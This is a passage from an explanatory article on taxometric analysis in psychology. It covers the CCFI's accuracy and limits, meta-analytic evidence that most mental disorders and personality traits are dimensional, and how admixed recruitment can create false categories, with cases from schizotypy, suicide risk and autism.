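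That is only a slight improvement, and an odd result in the same study helps to explain why. When Ruscio, Carney and colleagues picked one of the 39 base rates at random and averaged the three procedures' CCFIs at that rate, they still got the right answer 97.0 percent of the time. A bad guess about the size of the taxon therefore seems to reduce accuracy very little, at least in data like theirs. They still advise researchers who have diagnostic criteria to sort cases by them, since the top scorers may not be the same people who meet the criteria.

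### What the data must be like

Ruscio and Wang list the conditions that a data set should meet before anyone runs a taxometric procedure on it:

| Property | Recommended value |
|---|---|
| People in the sample | at least 300 |
| People in the conjectured taxon | at least 50, and at least 10 percent of the sample |
| Indicators | at least 2 |
| Response levels on each indicator | at least 4 |
| Validity of each indicator | at least 1.25 standard deviations |
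| Correlation between indicators within each group | at most 0.30 |

A data set that falls short on one of these guidelines can make up for it on another. For example, a very large sample might compensate for slightly weak indicators. Denson and Earleywine had nearly five times the minimum number of people, but their yes-or-no answers had two levels instead of four, and one of the seven symptoms had a validity of only 0.89.

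Validity and within-group correlation are hard to check because a researcher can calculate them only after sorting people into groups, and the true groups are unknown. Sorting by total score makes the data look better than they are. People with high totals tend to score high on every indicator, so the provisional groups lie far apart. Each group also covers only part of the range of totals, so the indicators correlate less within it.

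Ruscio and Wang give an example that shows the size of this effect, although they do not point it out. They created an artificial sample of 350 people with a real taxon. When they sorted the people by true membership, the indicators had an average validity of 1.82 and correlated at 0.24 inside the taxon and 0.28 inside the complement. Some pairs exceeded 0.30, and the program printed a warning. They then sorted the same people by total score, as a researcher with real data might have to. The average validity rose to 2.20, the correlations fell to 0.05 and 0.11, and the warning disappeared.

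Data from a continuum can also pass the check. Another of their artificial samples had no groups, but when the program split it in half by total score, the halves had an average validity of 1.63 and within-group correlations of 0.11 and 0.22. Meeting the recommended values is therefore not evidence that a taxon exists. Denson and Earleywine also split people by a total score, according to whether they had at least three of the seven symptoms. They took their high average validity (1.92) and very low within-group correlations (0.03) as a sign that their data were well suited to finding a category, but the way they split the sample probably explains part of both results.

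### One artificial sample from start to finish

RTaxometrics, a free package for the statistical language R, carries out all of these steps. It replaced earlier code by Ruscio, which researchers had used in all 37 taxometric studies that Ruscio and Wang found for 2011 to 2016.

Ruscio and Wang demonstrate the package on artificial data whose structure they know. Their easiest example has 600 people, 150 of them in the taxon, and four indicators that have validities between 1.72 and 2.05 and are almost uncorrelated within the groups. The package first checks the data against the recommended values and issues no warnings. It then builds the two comparison populations and runs MAMBAC with 50 cuts, MAXEIG with 50 overlapping windows, and L-Mode. With four indicators, MAMBAC and MAXEIG each produce 12 curves, which the package averages.

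The CCFIs were 0.932 for MAMBAC, 0.876 for MAXEIG and 0.871 for L-Mode, with a mean of 0.893. All three clearly indicate a category, which is correct. But the package had built the categorical comparison data from the true group membership, which no researcher with real data would know, and Ruscio and Wang warn that these scores are unrealistically good. The CCFI profile, which sorts people by total score, gave 0.724 for the same sample, still well above 0.60 but well below the mean of the other three.

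The example also required some human judgment. L-Mode's curve had a tall hump for the complement and a low one, near a factor score of 2, for the taxon. To find the taxon's hump, the package takes the highest point on the curve among scores above zero. Here that point was near zero, on the slope of the tall hump, so L-Mode estimated the base rate at 0.588. Ruscio and Wang noticed the mistake on the graph and started the search at 1 instead, which changed the estimate to 0.259. The true value was 0.25. The correction did not affect the CCFI, which compares whole curves.

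They ran three other samples through the package. The difficult categorical sample has 350 people and correlated indicators. The score in the middle column comes from sorting people by total score, using a guessed base rate of 30 percent.

| Artificial sample | Mean CCFI | CCFI from the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, ideal data | 0.893 | 0.724 |
| Two groups, difficult data | 0.742 | 0.635 |
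| Continuum, ideal data | 0.306 | 0.378 |
| Continuum, skewed scores with six levels | 0.330 | not calculated |

The skewed continuum shows the CCFI's advantage over reading curves by eye. Its MAMBAC curve was wavy, its MAXEIG curve was knotty, and its L-Mode curve was lumpy, so none resembled the old model curves. Experts could have disagreed about all three, but the curves for the dimensional comparison data were closer matches, and the CCFI correctly identified the variable as dimensional.

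### What the accuracy figures cover

The 99.4 percent figure comes from samples that mostly met the recommended conditions. Ruscio, Walters and colleagues generated 50,000 categorical and 50,000 dimensional samples, with properties chosen at random from fixed ranges. Each sample had 300 to 1,000 people and three to eight indicators. In the categorical samples, the taxon made up 10 to 50 percent of people, and indicator validities ranged from 1.25 to 2.00. Indicators in these samples correlated at 0 to 0.30 within groups, and one group could have up to four times the variance of the other. Score distributions ranged from normal to strongly skewed with many extreme values.

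The study's lower limits for sample size, base rate and validity, and its upper limit for within-group correlation, match the recommended values, so it gives no accuracy rate for samples outside them. A researcher who sorts people into groups by total score may not know that the data fall outside these limits, because the sorting hides weak validity and high within-group correlations.

The simulations also used a single algorithm, which Ruscio and Walter Kaczetow published in 2008, to generate both the test samples that stood in for real data and the method's comparison data. Continuous factors generated the dimensional test samples in much the same way as the dimensional comparison population, so a close match was likely. Real data may follow neither model. They could contain three groups, for instance, and the CCFI would still be a number between 0 and 1. The CCFI can also be high for a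 continuum if researchers recruited patients and healthy volunteers separately and pooled them.

The test was strict in one respect, because the program built the categorical comparison data without using true group membership. It estimated the base rate from the MAMBAC and MAXEIG curves and assigned the top scorers to the taxon, as a researcher without diagnostic criteria would. Still, independent tests with other data generators would be more convincing. Ruscio, Carney and colleagues cite ten studies as evidence that the CCFI works, but Ruscio or his frequent coauthor Glenn Walters helped write all ten.

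Half of the test samples were categorical, but the share among real constructs may be much lower. Suppose that one construct in ten is categorical and that the CCFI is right for 98 percent of each kind. Among 1,000 constructs, it would correctly classify 98 of the 100 categorical ones and misclassify 18 of the 900 dimensional ones as categorical. Of the 116 reported categories, 18 would be false, or about 16 percent.

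The share of reported categories that are false is larger when some indicators are weak. Ruscio, Carney and colleagues made 5,000 samples in which two indicators had half their usual validity, between 0.62 and 1.00. Without an ambiguous range, the CCFI was right for 94.9 percent of the categorical samples and 92.7 percent of the dimensional ones. At those rates, if one construct in ten is categorical, about 41 percent of reported categories would be false. Dropping the two weak indicators raised accuracy to 98.5 percent for categorical samples but lowered it to 87.0 percent for dimensional ones. More than half of the reported categories would then be false. An ambiguous range would remove some of these errors, but a single study that reports a category is much weaker evidence than an accuracy rate of 98 or 99 percent suggests.

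## What has taxometric research found about mental disorders and personality?

Most of the constructs that psychologists have tested with taxometric procedures look like dimensions, and the share that look like categories has fallen as scoring has improved. The evidence comes mainly from two reviews led by Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne. The first, *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2011), covered 177 articles with a combined sample of more than 533,000 people. The articles contained 311 findings, each a conclusion about one construct in one sample. The researchers who ran the studies interpreted 38.9 percent of these findings as taxonic, meaning category-like.

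Taxonic findings were less common in newer and methodologically stronger studies, and in studies that used the CCFI. Haslam, Holland and Kuppens adjusted for these differences with a regression model and estimated that the true rate was 14 percent. They concluded that many influential early reports of categories were probably spurious. This was the first sign of a reversal, but the estimate depended on the model, and fewer than half of the findings it was based on had a CCFI.

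### The 2020 meta-analysis

Nine years later there were enough CCFIs to analyze on their own. In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020) added 102 newer articles to the original 177. Of these, 183 articles reported CCFIs, for a total of 317 findings. They averaged each finding's CCFIs across procedures and treated averages between 0.45 and 0.55 as ambiguous. By that rule, 240 findings (75.7 percent) were dimensional, 53 (16.7 percent) were taxonic and 24 (7.6 percent) were ambiguous. They estimated the overall mean CCFI at 0.40 (95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42).

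The index's known error rates are too low to explain all 53 taxonic findings. If all 317 findings concerned dimensions, a 2 percent error rate would yield about six false categories, and the 7.3 percent rate from simulations with weak indicators would yield about 23. So either some of the categories are real, or some of the studies have flaws that the simulations left out.

Haslam and colleagues sorted the findings into 17 domains, and the table shows the ten most relevant here. "Other externalizing disorders" are problems of conduct and impulse control, such as explosive anger and problem gambling.

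| Domain | Taxonic findings with the CCFI | Mean CCFI | Taxonic findings without the CCFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood disorders | 5 of 25 | 0.39 | 9 of 23 |
| Anxiety disorders | 1 of 44 | 0.33 | 14 of 27 |
| Eating disorders | 5 of 12 | 0.50 | 12 of 17 |
| Substance use disorders | 8 of 19 | 0.49 | no findings |
| Other externalizing disorders | 4 of 15 | 0.42 | no findings |
| Schizotypy | 1 of 11 | 0.39 | 29 of 33 |
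| Other personality disorders | 1 of 35 | 0.30 | 5 of 8 |
| Childhood disorders | 6 of 15 | 0.50 | 1 of 9 |
| Normal personality | 0 of 52 | 0.34 | 7 of 28 |
| Sexuality | 6 of 28 | 0.42 | 2 of 3 |
| All 17 domains | 53 of 317 | 0.39 | 107 of 185 |

No domain was clearly taxonic. The confidence interval for the average lay entirely below 0.50 in seven domains, including mood disorders, anxiety disorders and normal personality, and included 0.50 in the other ten. A domain average near 0.50 is weak evidence about any one disorder, because a domain with some real categories and some continua would have the same average as one in which every result was ambiguous. Substance use may well be a mixed domain, since eight of its 19 findings were taxonic.

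Haslam and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the average CCFI for all the domains of psychopathology, estimated at 0.42, and that for all the domains of normal variation, estimated at 0.36 (p = 0.07). They concluded that categories are no more appropriate for diagnosing disorders than for describing personalities, although many people assume that normal traits vary by degree while a mental disorder is something a person either has or doesn't have.

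That conclusion is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. A p-value of 0.07 does not show that two averages are equal, and by the paper's own counts, 35 of 198 findings on psychopathology were taxonic (18 percent), compared with 11 of 106 on normal variation (10 percent). Six of those 11 concerned sexuality. Disorders may therefore be categorical somewhat more often than ordinary traits are. But a large majority of findings in both groups were not taxonic, and none of the 52 findings on normal personality was.

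Personality disorders also looked more dimensional than other disorders. Together with schizotypy, they had an estimated CCFI of 0.35, significantly lower than the 0.44 for the rest of psychopathology.

### Why older studies found more categories

Of the 185 findings without a CCFI, 107 (57.8 percent) were taxonic, compared with 16.7 percent of those with one. For anxiety disorders, the rate was about half without the index and one in 44 with it.

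Haslam and colleagues also compared the two sets of findings after adjusting for domain, since the older studies had tested a different mix of constructs. They report that a dimensional conclusion was 4.88 times more probable with the index than without it. This can't be a ratio of probabilities, because about 42 percent of the findings without the index were dimensional, and 4.88 times 42 percent is more than 200 percent. Their regression coefficient, which is in log odds, implies that the odds of a dimensional conclusion were about 5.8 times higher with the index. In terms of raw probabilities, dimensional conclusions were a little less than twice as common with it.

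Among the findings that used the index, scores did not depend significantly on the year of publication. This suggests that the change in scoring was the main cause, though researchers who once hoped to find categories might also have come to expect continua.

The disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong. The older studies may have misclassified skewed scores as small taxa, or the CCFI may be biased toward continua. The simulations favor the first explanation, although the same algorithm created both the test samples and the comparison data. Biological sex, an accepted category, provides a check that doesn't depend on that algorithm. Studies using the CCFI have classified it as taxonic three times, so the index can find a category in real data, at least when the indicators are good and both groups are large.

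Childhood disorders are an exception to the trend, since taxonic findings were more common in studies that used the index than in those that did not. These disorders include autism, for which results depend heavily on how researchers recruited their samples.

### Schizotypy

Meehl developed taxometrics to find schizotypes, who he thought formed a distinct category. According to *Genetics, Cognition, and Neurobiology of Schizotypal Personality*, he estimated that about 10 percent of the population had the inherited defect. The psychologists Hans Eysenck and Gordon Claridge instead viewed schizotypy as a personality trait that everyone has to some degree, with schizophrenia at the high extreme.

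Golden and Meehl tested the theory with MMPI items in their 1979 article, *Detection of the Schizoid Taxon with MMPI Indicators*. Other researchers then used questionnaires about magical beliefs, strange perceptions and lack of pleasure in other people's company. Lenzenweger and Korfine published *Confirming the Latent Structure and Base Rate of Schizotypy* in 1992, and a replication followed in 1995. Of the 33 findings on schizotypy that did not use the CCFI, 29 were taxonic, so the claim seemed to have replicated better than most in the psychology of personality.

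Skewed scores can produce a small base rate even when there is no taxon. This weakens the evidence from agreement on the taxon's size, although such agreement is the kind of risky numerical prediction that Meehl recommended. For example, a trait might have no groups, with most people scoring near the bottom and the number of people falling exponentially toward the top. If the first and last cuts each leave 5 percent of people at the end, the MAMBAC curve is about three times as high on the right as on the left, and the traditional formula gives a base rate of 0.25. If the cuts leave 1 percent, it gives 0.18, and more skewed scores give even lower values. Most people answer no to most questions about magical beliefs or strange perceptions, so studies with similar questionnaires could have agreed on a small taxon because their scores were skewed in similar ways.

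The result changed when studies used comparison data, which have the same skew as the real data. Only one of the 11 findings that used the CCFI was taxonic. Haslam and colleagues consider it prudent to infer that schizotypy is dimensional, but acknowledge that substantial disagreement remains.

That seems right, but the evidence is weaker than it is for anxiety or normal personality. There are only eleven findings, and the confidence interval for schizotypy runs from 0.27 to 0.54. The simulations that established the CCFI's accuracy also included no taxon smaller than 10 percent, so Meehl's taxon would be at the edge of the range they covered. *The Duality of Schizotypy*, a 2014 article, suggests that questionnaires about stronger, more symptom-like experiences may tend to produce discontinuities, while others favor a continuum.

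### Depression

The evidence that depression is a category was never as strong. Of the findings on mood disorders, 9 of the 23 made without the CCFI were taxonic, compared with 5 of the 25 made with it. These figures also cover mania, prolonged grief and proposed subtypes of depression. At least two studies using the CCFI have found a depressive taxon, but more have not.

On current evidence, therefore, depression most likely varies by degree. However, five of 25 findings were taxonic, which is more than the simulated error rates would suggest if all mood disorders were continua. Haslam and colleagues nevertheless consider the question nearly settled. They see little value in further taxometric studies of mood disorders, anxiety disorders or personality, and recommend that researchers study the few constructs that might be categories.

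### The candidates that remain

To find those constructs, Haslam and colleagues looked for replicated taxonic findings. At least two research groups had to have found a category using the CCFI, and most findings for the construct had to be taxonic. Thirteen constructs had more than one taxonic finding. They excluded depression and subtypes of autism because dimensional or ambiguous findings outnumbered the taxonic ones. They also excluded alcohol dependence, nicotine addiction, sexual orientation and religious fundamentalism because no second group had replicated the result.

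Apart from biological sex, six candidates remained: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of anger out of proportion to their cause), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia.

The evidence for most of the six is thin, since five have only two taxonic findings each. Pedophilia has four, but three other findings on it were not taxonic. Suicide risk would leave the list if the reviewers counted a nontaxonic finding on suicidal thoughts. The list includes alcohol use disorder but not alcohol dependence, although the current American diagnostic manual has merged dependence into alcohol use disorder.

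Chance alone probably does not explain six candidates. The meta-analysis covered more than 100 constructs, with about three findings for each. If 100 continua were each tested three times, and each test had a 7 percent chance of wrongly indicating a category, one or two of them would have mostly taxonic findings. However, this calculation assumes that errors in different studies are unrelated. Two research groups that recruit people the same way, or use questionnaires with the same defect, can make the same errors.

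The meta-analysis supports requiring replication by a second research group. Three quarters of the systematic variation in CCFIs was between articles, and none was between different samples in the same article. A researcher who repeats an analysis in a second sample, with the same measures and choices, therefore tends to get a similar score. Besides alcohol dependence, three candidates failed the requirement, and all three had been replicated only within a single article.

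Whether problem gambling looks like a category can depend on how it is measured. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* summarizes three studies. One used two screening questionnaires in a British national survey and found strong evidence for a category with both. Another, of 3,000 people in South African cities, found modest evidence for a category. The third analyzed people's online sports betting and found no evidence for one. Problem gamblers may be a distinct group that doesn't show up in betting records, or the questionnaires may make a difference of degree look like a category.

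Most of the candidate categories are tied to a specific behavior. Haslam and colleagues speculate that such categories could arise through learning, as a person is drawn deeper into drinking or gambling. But these findings call for caution, because people who never drink or gamble will answer no to every question about the problems these behaviors cause. A survey that includes them will contain a large block of identical scores, whether the disorder is a category or a dimension among people who do drink or gamble.

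### Video gaming

Psychiatrists modeled the diagnosis of compulsive video gaming partly on gambling disorder, so if problem gambling is a category, compulsive gaming might be one too. The 2025 study of internet gaming disorder tested this in 36,630 ninth-grade pupils in the German state of Lower Saxony. The pupils rated 18 statements about their gaming over the past year, two for each of the nine criteria in the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5. The researchers also analyzed four of the criteria separately, to match the narrower definition in the World Health Organization's ICD-11.

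The results were clearly dimensional. The CCFI profile score was 0.311 for the DSM-5 criteria and 0.175 for the ICD-11 criteria. For the same two sets of criteria, the scores were 0.162 and 0.046 among boys, and 0.390 and 0.268 among girls. Even the highest score, 0.390, is below both of the ranges usually treated as ambiguous, so it counts as dimensional.

Among pupils who did not meet the criteria for the disorder, the indicators correlated at 0.42 on average for DSM-5 and 0.51 for ICD-11, above the recommended maximum of 0.30. The researchers respond that a continuum would produce correlations this high within the supposed groups. That is reasonable, but the correlations also made the data less suited to detecting a category if one existed. All the answers were self-reports from pupils of about 15, and adults in treatment for compulsive gaming might give a different result.

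### Suicidal thoughts and suicidal acts

Suicide risk was already the weakest of the six candidates, and two studies from 2026 have made its status less clear. *Persistently ambiguous* (Carvalho, Machado and colleagues, 2026) analyzed suicidal thoughts in two groups of Brazilian adults who answered online questionnaires, using three indicators in each group and an assumed base rate of 25 percent.

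| Sample | MAMBAC | MAXEIG | L-Mode | Mean CCFI | CCFI from the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 547 people, Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 989 people, Suicidal Ideation Attributes Scale | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

MAMBAC results leaned toward a category in both samples, while MAXEIG and L-Mode results leaned toward a continuum. The estimated base rates also differed, from 0.15 to 0.62 in the first sample and from 0.21 to 0.72 in the second. Carvalho and colleagues treat CCFI scores from 0.40 to 0.60 as ambiguous, and both means and both profile scores fall in that range. An earlier meta-analysis they cite found a similar mean CCFI of 0.48 for suicidal thoughts.

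Carvalho and colleagues argue that these consistently ambiguous results are informative. They suggest that some parts of suicidal thinking, such as how often the thoughts occur, may vary by degree, while others, such as the emergence of an active wish to die, may involve a sharper break. This is possible, but the results are less consistent than they appear. The meta-analysis used a narrower range for ambiguous scores, 0.45 to 0.55, under which the profile score of 0.57 would indicate a category and the score of 0.43 a continuum. Samples of this size with only three indicators may contain too little information to distinguish the two.

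From the 2,014 respondents in the first sample, Carvalho and colleagues excluded those who scored zero on both of the questionnaire's screening items. This removed people with no suicidal thoughts, who could have created an artificial group at zero. But if the real boundary lies between people who have such thoughts and people who don't, the exclusion removed most of one side of it. They repeated the analysis with everyone included, and the result was still ambiguous.

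Earlier studies may have disagreed about whether suicide risk is a category or a continuum because they mixed suicidal thoughts with acts, or men with women. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in the latent structure of suicide risk*, counted two earlier studies that found a category and four that found a continuum. Women made up more than 70 percent of the sample in all four studies that found a continuum, while men made up more than 70 percent in one of the two that found a category.

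Park and colleagues therefore analyzed 384 men and 668 women separately, all outpatients with mood disorders at a hospital in Seoul. One set of indicators concerned suicidal thoughts, including how long they lasted and whether patients felt their death would be a relief to others. The other concerned acting on the thoughts: current plans, past attempts, and whether anything held the patient back.

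| Indicators | Men, mean CCFI | Women, mean CCFI |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Acting on the thoughts | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Only men's scores for acting on suicidal thoughts suggested a category. The difference between 0.60 and 0.38 is unlikely to be chance, because it is about three and a half times its standard error. This assumes that each value has a standard error of 0.044, the estimate for a mean of three procedures. The women's results remained dimensional when Park and colleagues drew a smaller sample of women that matched the men in size and age distribution.

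It is less clear whether men's risk is categorical. L-Mode gave a score of only 0.45 for the same indicators, and the CCFI profile gave 0.58, which is taxonic under the narrow range but ambiguous under the wide one. The profile also put the base rate at 0.63, so the high-risk group would contain almost two thirds of the male patients, although 47 percent of the men had ever attempted suicide. A group that large would do little to help a clinic decide whom to watch most closely. The study is a good reason to analyze men and women separately in future, but the evidence for a male suicide taxon needs replication.

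### Could the studies be missing rare categories?

Many mental disorders affect at most a few percent of people. A community sample might contain so few members of a taxon that the procedures would detect only the variation among nonmembers. If this happened often, small samples would partly explain why the large majority of findings are dimensional. Haslam and colleagues give four reasons to doubt this explanation.

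They point out that taxometric researchers know how large a sample they need. This is weak evidence, since researchers may know the requirement without meeting it. The median sample in their collection had about 965 people. If a disorder affects 1 percent of the population, about ten people in a sample of that size would have it, well short of the 50 that Ruscio and Wang recommend.

They also note that samples have grown while findings have become more dimensional. But researchers adopted the CCFI over the same period, which would have reduced the number of taxonic findings even if sample sizes had not changed.

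Their comparison within the CCFI findings is more useful because it avoids that problem. If small sample sizes were causing studies to miss taxa, larger samples should have higher CCFIs. They had slightly lower ones, although the difference was not significant. This counts against the idea that studies have often missed moderately rare taxa because their samples were too small. It is less informative about very rare taxa, which even most of the larger samples might have missed.

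The best of the four arguments compares community samples with clinical samples, where disorders are much more common. For psychopathology, the mean CCFI was 0.410 in community samples and 0.401 in clinical ones. If rarity were the main reason for dimensional results, the clinical samples should have produced clearly higher scores. The comparison is imperfect, because studies of the two kinds of sample did not necessarily test the same disorders, and a clinic that treats only depression may have too few people without depression to form a complement. Even so, the result is hard to explain if many common diagnoses are categories.

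Researchers can also test directly for a small taxon by building the categorical comparison data with a low base rate. In *Dimensional psychotic experiences in adolescence*, Taylor, Freeman and Ronald (2016) did this with a community sample of teenagers. When they assumed a taxon of 7 percent, the CCFI rose from 0.14 to 0.32 for MAXCOV and from 0.19 to 0.41 for L-Mode. Both scores still favored a continuum, but much less strongly, so a clearly dimensional score can depend partly on assuming that the taxon is large.

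Toffalini and colleagues note that the number of people in a taxon matters more than their share of the sample, so a very large sample can partly compensate for a low base rate. In the German survey, a gaming taxon of 1 percent would have had about 366 members. The CCFI stayed below 0.50 at every base rate the researchers tried, down to 2.5 percent. A small gaming taxon is therefore unlikely, though they did not test base rates as low as 1 percent.

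Together, these arguments make it unlikely that rarity explains the dimensional results for common conditions such as depression and anxiety. They are much less convincing for a disorder that affects one person in a hundred. A general-population study would need about 5,000 people to include 50 cases, which is more than five times the median sample size. Many researchers have taken the easier approach of combining patients from clinics with people recruited elsewhere. This raises the base rate but can also produce an apparent category that doesn't exist in the population.

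## Can the way people are recruited create a false category?

Recruitment can create two distinct groups in a sample even if the population doesn't have them. Suppose a researcher recruits 200 patients from an autism clinic and 200 volunteers from a university. Few people in the sample will have moderately strong autistic traits, because the patients have very strong ones and most of the volunteers are near the average. The gap looks like a boundary between two kinds of people. Taxometric researchers call such an apparent category a pseudotaxon. They call combining separately selected groups into one sample admixture or compound sampling, and researchers usually do it to get enough cases of a rare condition.

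Toffalini and colleagues warn against three versions of the practice. The first is to merge patients and volunteers, as in the example above. The second is to pick subgroups from one large sample by different criteria and discard everyone else. For instance, taking the top tenth and the bottom half of scorers on a screening questionnaire removes the middle of a continuum. The third is to remove people from the control group so that patients make up a larger share of the sample. Even when the removals are random, deleting nine out of ten controls produces the same mixture as recruiting ten times as many patients.

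Admixture is common. Of the 502 findings that Haslam and colleagues collected, 98 came from merged samples and 19 from subgroups cut out of a single sample.

### A false category in simulated data

Toffalini and colleagues simulated a normally distributed trait with no groups in it. Each of three indicators was the trait plus random noise, and the trait accounted for most of the variance. Everyone above the 99th percentile of the trait received a diagnosis. A sample of 1,000 people from the general population therefore included about ten diagnosed people, and the researchers added another 1,000 diagnosed people to it.

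The additions drastically change the sample's shape. The diagnostic cutoff lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. In the original sample, about 57 people fall between 1.5 standard deviations and the cutoff, so they outnumber the diagnosed by almost six to one. The merged sample still has only about 57 of them, but it has 1,010 diagnosed people.

Adding patients to a general-population sample can give a MAXCOV curve a peak like the one a real taxon would produce, even when the trait is continuous. Suppose the trait explains 60 percent of the variance in each indicator, and each indicator has a variance of 1 in the general population. Among low scorers on the input indicator, nearly everyone comes from the general population, and the covariance of the other two indicators is about 0.24, as it would be at every input score if no patients had been added. Where added patients and other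 people are equally common, the covariance rises to about 0.56, because the patients score much higher than the others on both indicators. Among high scorers, nearly everyone is an added patient, and these patients differ so little on the trait that the covariance falls to about 0.1.

Toffalini and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times, then repeated it with 2,000 people from the general population and no added patients.

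| Typical CCFI | With added patients | General population only |
|---|---|---|
| MAMBAC | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| MAXEIG | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| L-Mode | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| All three combined | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Middle 95 percent of combined scores | 0.83 to 0.92 | 0.40 to 0.58 |

With added patients, the combined score never fell below 0.80. A larger sample would not have helped, because the merged sample does contain two groups and the CCFI correctly detects them, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the population contains them too.

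Even without added patients, the median of 0.47 lies inside the narrower ambiguous range, and some samples scored high enough to count as taxonic. Toffalini and colleagues blame nuisance covariance, since the indicators correlated at about 0.60 among undiagnosed people, twice the recommended maximum. They suspect that this is almost unavoidable on a continuum, because indicators must depend strongly on the trait to separate diagnosed people from everyone else, and that shared dependence makes them correlate. The low base rate may also have contributed, since a sample of 2,000 contains only about 20 people above the cutoff.

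Admixture also caused errors in a Gaussian mixture model, which tests whether one bell-shaped group or two describe the scores better. The results strongly favored two groups in the merged samples, but correctly favored one in the samples without added patients. Agreement between taxometric analysis and a clustering method therefore doesn't rule out this error.

The simulation may exaggerate the usual effect because its simulated diagnosis follows the trait perfectly. Real clinicians diagnose some people with moderate traits and miss others with strong ones, which would fill in part of the gap. Toffalini and colleagues do consider the share of people recruited separately, half of the merged sample, broadly typical of the studies they reviewed.

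### How much does admixture matter in practice?

The simulation accompanied a review of 14 articles reporting taxometric studies of autism, ADHD, dyslexia and language impairment. The articles contain 85 analyses, of which 28 indicated a category. Toffalini and colleagues found or strongly suspected admixture in 31 of the analyses. Of those 31, 20 (64.5 percent) indicated a category, compared with eight of the other 54 (14.8 percent).

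That large difference partly reflects a difference between autism and ADHD. Autism accounts for 21 of the 28 taxonic results, and all four articles that tested whether autism itself is a category used admixture to some degree. Two articles on ADHD supplied 37 of the 54 analyses without admixture. If autism were a real category and ADHD a continuum, the same pattern could appear even without any effect from admixture.

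Haslam and colleagues tested whether these sampling methods affected the CCFI across all 317 findings that had one, adjusting for the domain of the construct. They estimated that merging separate samples would raise an average CCFI of 0.40 to only about 0.41 (p = 0.60), or to about 0.47 at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. They estimated that cutting subgroups out of one sample would raise it to about 0.65, but there were so few such findings that this could be chance (p = 0.08).

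Admixture probably doesn't explain most of the taxonic findings in the wider literature. But its average effect is taken across studies with very different designs. Merging two samples creates a gap only if they lie far apart on the construct, and many merged samples may not. The effect could therefore be small on average but large in studies that combine autistic children with typical children in roughly equal numbers.

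### ADHD and language impairment

The evidence that ADHD is a continuum is fairly strong, because studies with different designs agree. All five articles that tested ADHD as a disorder found a continuum. Two used general-population samples, one in Australia and one in the United States. Another used a sample of people whom doctors had referred to a clinic. About 72 percent of them had ADHD, so a shortage of cases can't explain the result. A study of adults mixed clinical and nonclinical participants, a design that favors finding a category, and still found a continuum.

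Language impairment also looks dimensional, but only two studies have tested it, both by the same researcher. He or she used MAMBAC alone, with two indicators, and judged the curves by eye. At the assumed base rates of 4 to 10 percent, samples of about 600 children would contain roughly 60 cases at most. The second study also included tests at base rates of 16 to 17 percent, or about 100 cases, and the result did not change.

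The other four articles in the review looked for subtypes within autism, ADHD or dyslexia, and all reported some categories. Toffalini and colleagues point out that diagnosis itself can create admixture in such samples. For example, children might qualify as dyslexic if they score below a cutoff on either of two partly independent tests. The diagnosed sample would then contain many children who are weak on one test or the other and none who are only slightly weak on both, which could look like two subtypes.

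### The case that autism is a category

All four articles on autism as a disorder mostly favored a category. Haslam and colleagues listed autism among their six candidate taxa, so it matters whether recruitment could have produced these results.

Recruitment could easily have created a false category in one study of autistic traits. *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits* (James, Dubey and colleagues, 2016) analyzed questionnaires from 1,139 adults. Some were students, and 311 came from Reddit, where the researchers had advertised in forums on autism and Asperger's syndrome and in general research forums. They did not record how many people came from each forum or how many had a diagnosis. The CCFIs ranged from above 0.60 to 0.86, which favored a category. James and colleagues argued that an ideal taxometric sample will differ from the general population because it needs a wide range of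 scores. It does need that range, but recruiting from autism forums may also add a separate cluster of high scorers.

*Categorical versus dimensional structure of autism spectrum disorder* (Frazier, Chetcuti and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for an autism taxon. It pooled seven samples, with 512 to 16,755 people in each analysis, and used ten sets of indicators. Some came from parents' questionnaires, others from clinicians' observations, and four from eye-tracking, which recorded where participants looked while viewing social scenes and other stimuli. The eye-tracking data are valuable because they don't depend on ratings by parents or clinicians, who may rate children as fitting a category if they already think of autism as one.

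Mean CCFIs ranged from 0.52 to 0.75. Nine of the ten sets were taxonic under the narrow ambiguous range, and six under the wide one. The parents' questionnaire with the most participants gave the highest scores, from 0.71 to 0.75. The eye-tracking sets, which were the least open to human expectations, gave some of the weaker support, with scores from 0.52 to 0.63.

Frazier and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that admixture explains their results:

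- The comparison groups included children with other neurodevelopmental disorders, who should fill part of the gap between autistic and typical children.
- A category also appeared in data from a single sample, and when they excluded participants with reduced cognitive and language ability.
- Many indicators were weak or highly correlated within groups, which should make a category harder to find.

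The first reason is partly convincing. Children with other disorders made up only 10 percent of the sample behind the highest scores. They made up a third of the sample for another questionnaire completed by parents, which still had a mean score of 0.65, but that mean depends heavily on MAXEIG, which gave 0.84, while MAMBAC and L-Mode gave 0.58 and 0.54.

The other two are less convincing. A single sample can still contain separately recruited groups, and autistic participants made up between 45 and 81 percent of each data set, many times their share of the population. As for correlated indicators, the simulation by Toffalini and colleagues had a nuisance correlation of 0.60 among undiagnosed people, and admixture still raised the CCFI to 0.88.

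*Probing the overarching continuum theory*, a 2023 study of children with autism, children with ADHD and typically developing children, makes a different argument. Its taxometric analyses mostly indicated a category for autism but a continuum for ADHD, whereas admixture alone should have made both conditions look categorical. However, ADHD is more common than autism, so children with ADHD may be closer to typical children on the relevant traits, in which case merging the groups would leave a smaller gap.

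### Brothers and sisters without a diagnosis

*Validation of Proposed DSM-5 Criteria for Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Frazier, Youngstrom and colleagues, 2011) used data from an American online registry for families with at least one autistic child, in which parents described the symptoms of all their children. Parents might exaggerate the contrast between their children, rating an autistic child as very severely affected and a brother or sister as very healthy. Frazier's group therefore also looked for an autism category among the undiagnosed siblings alone.

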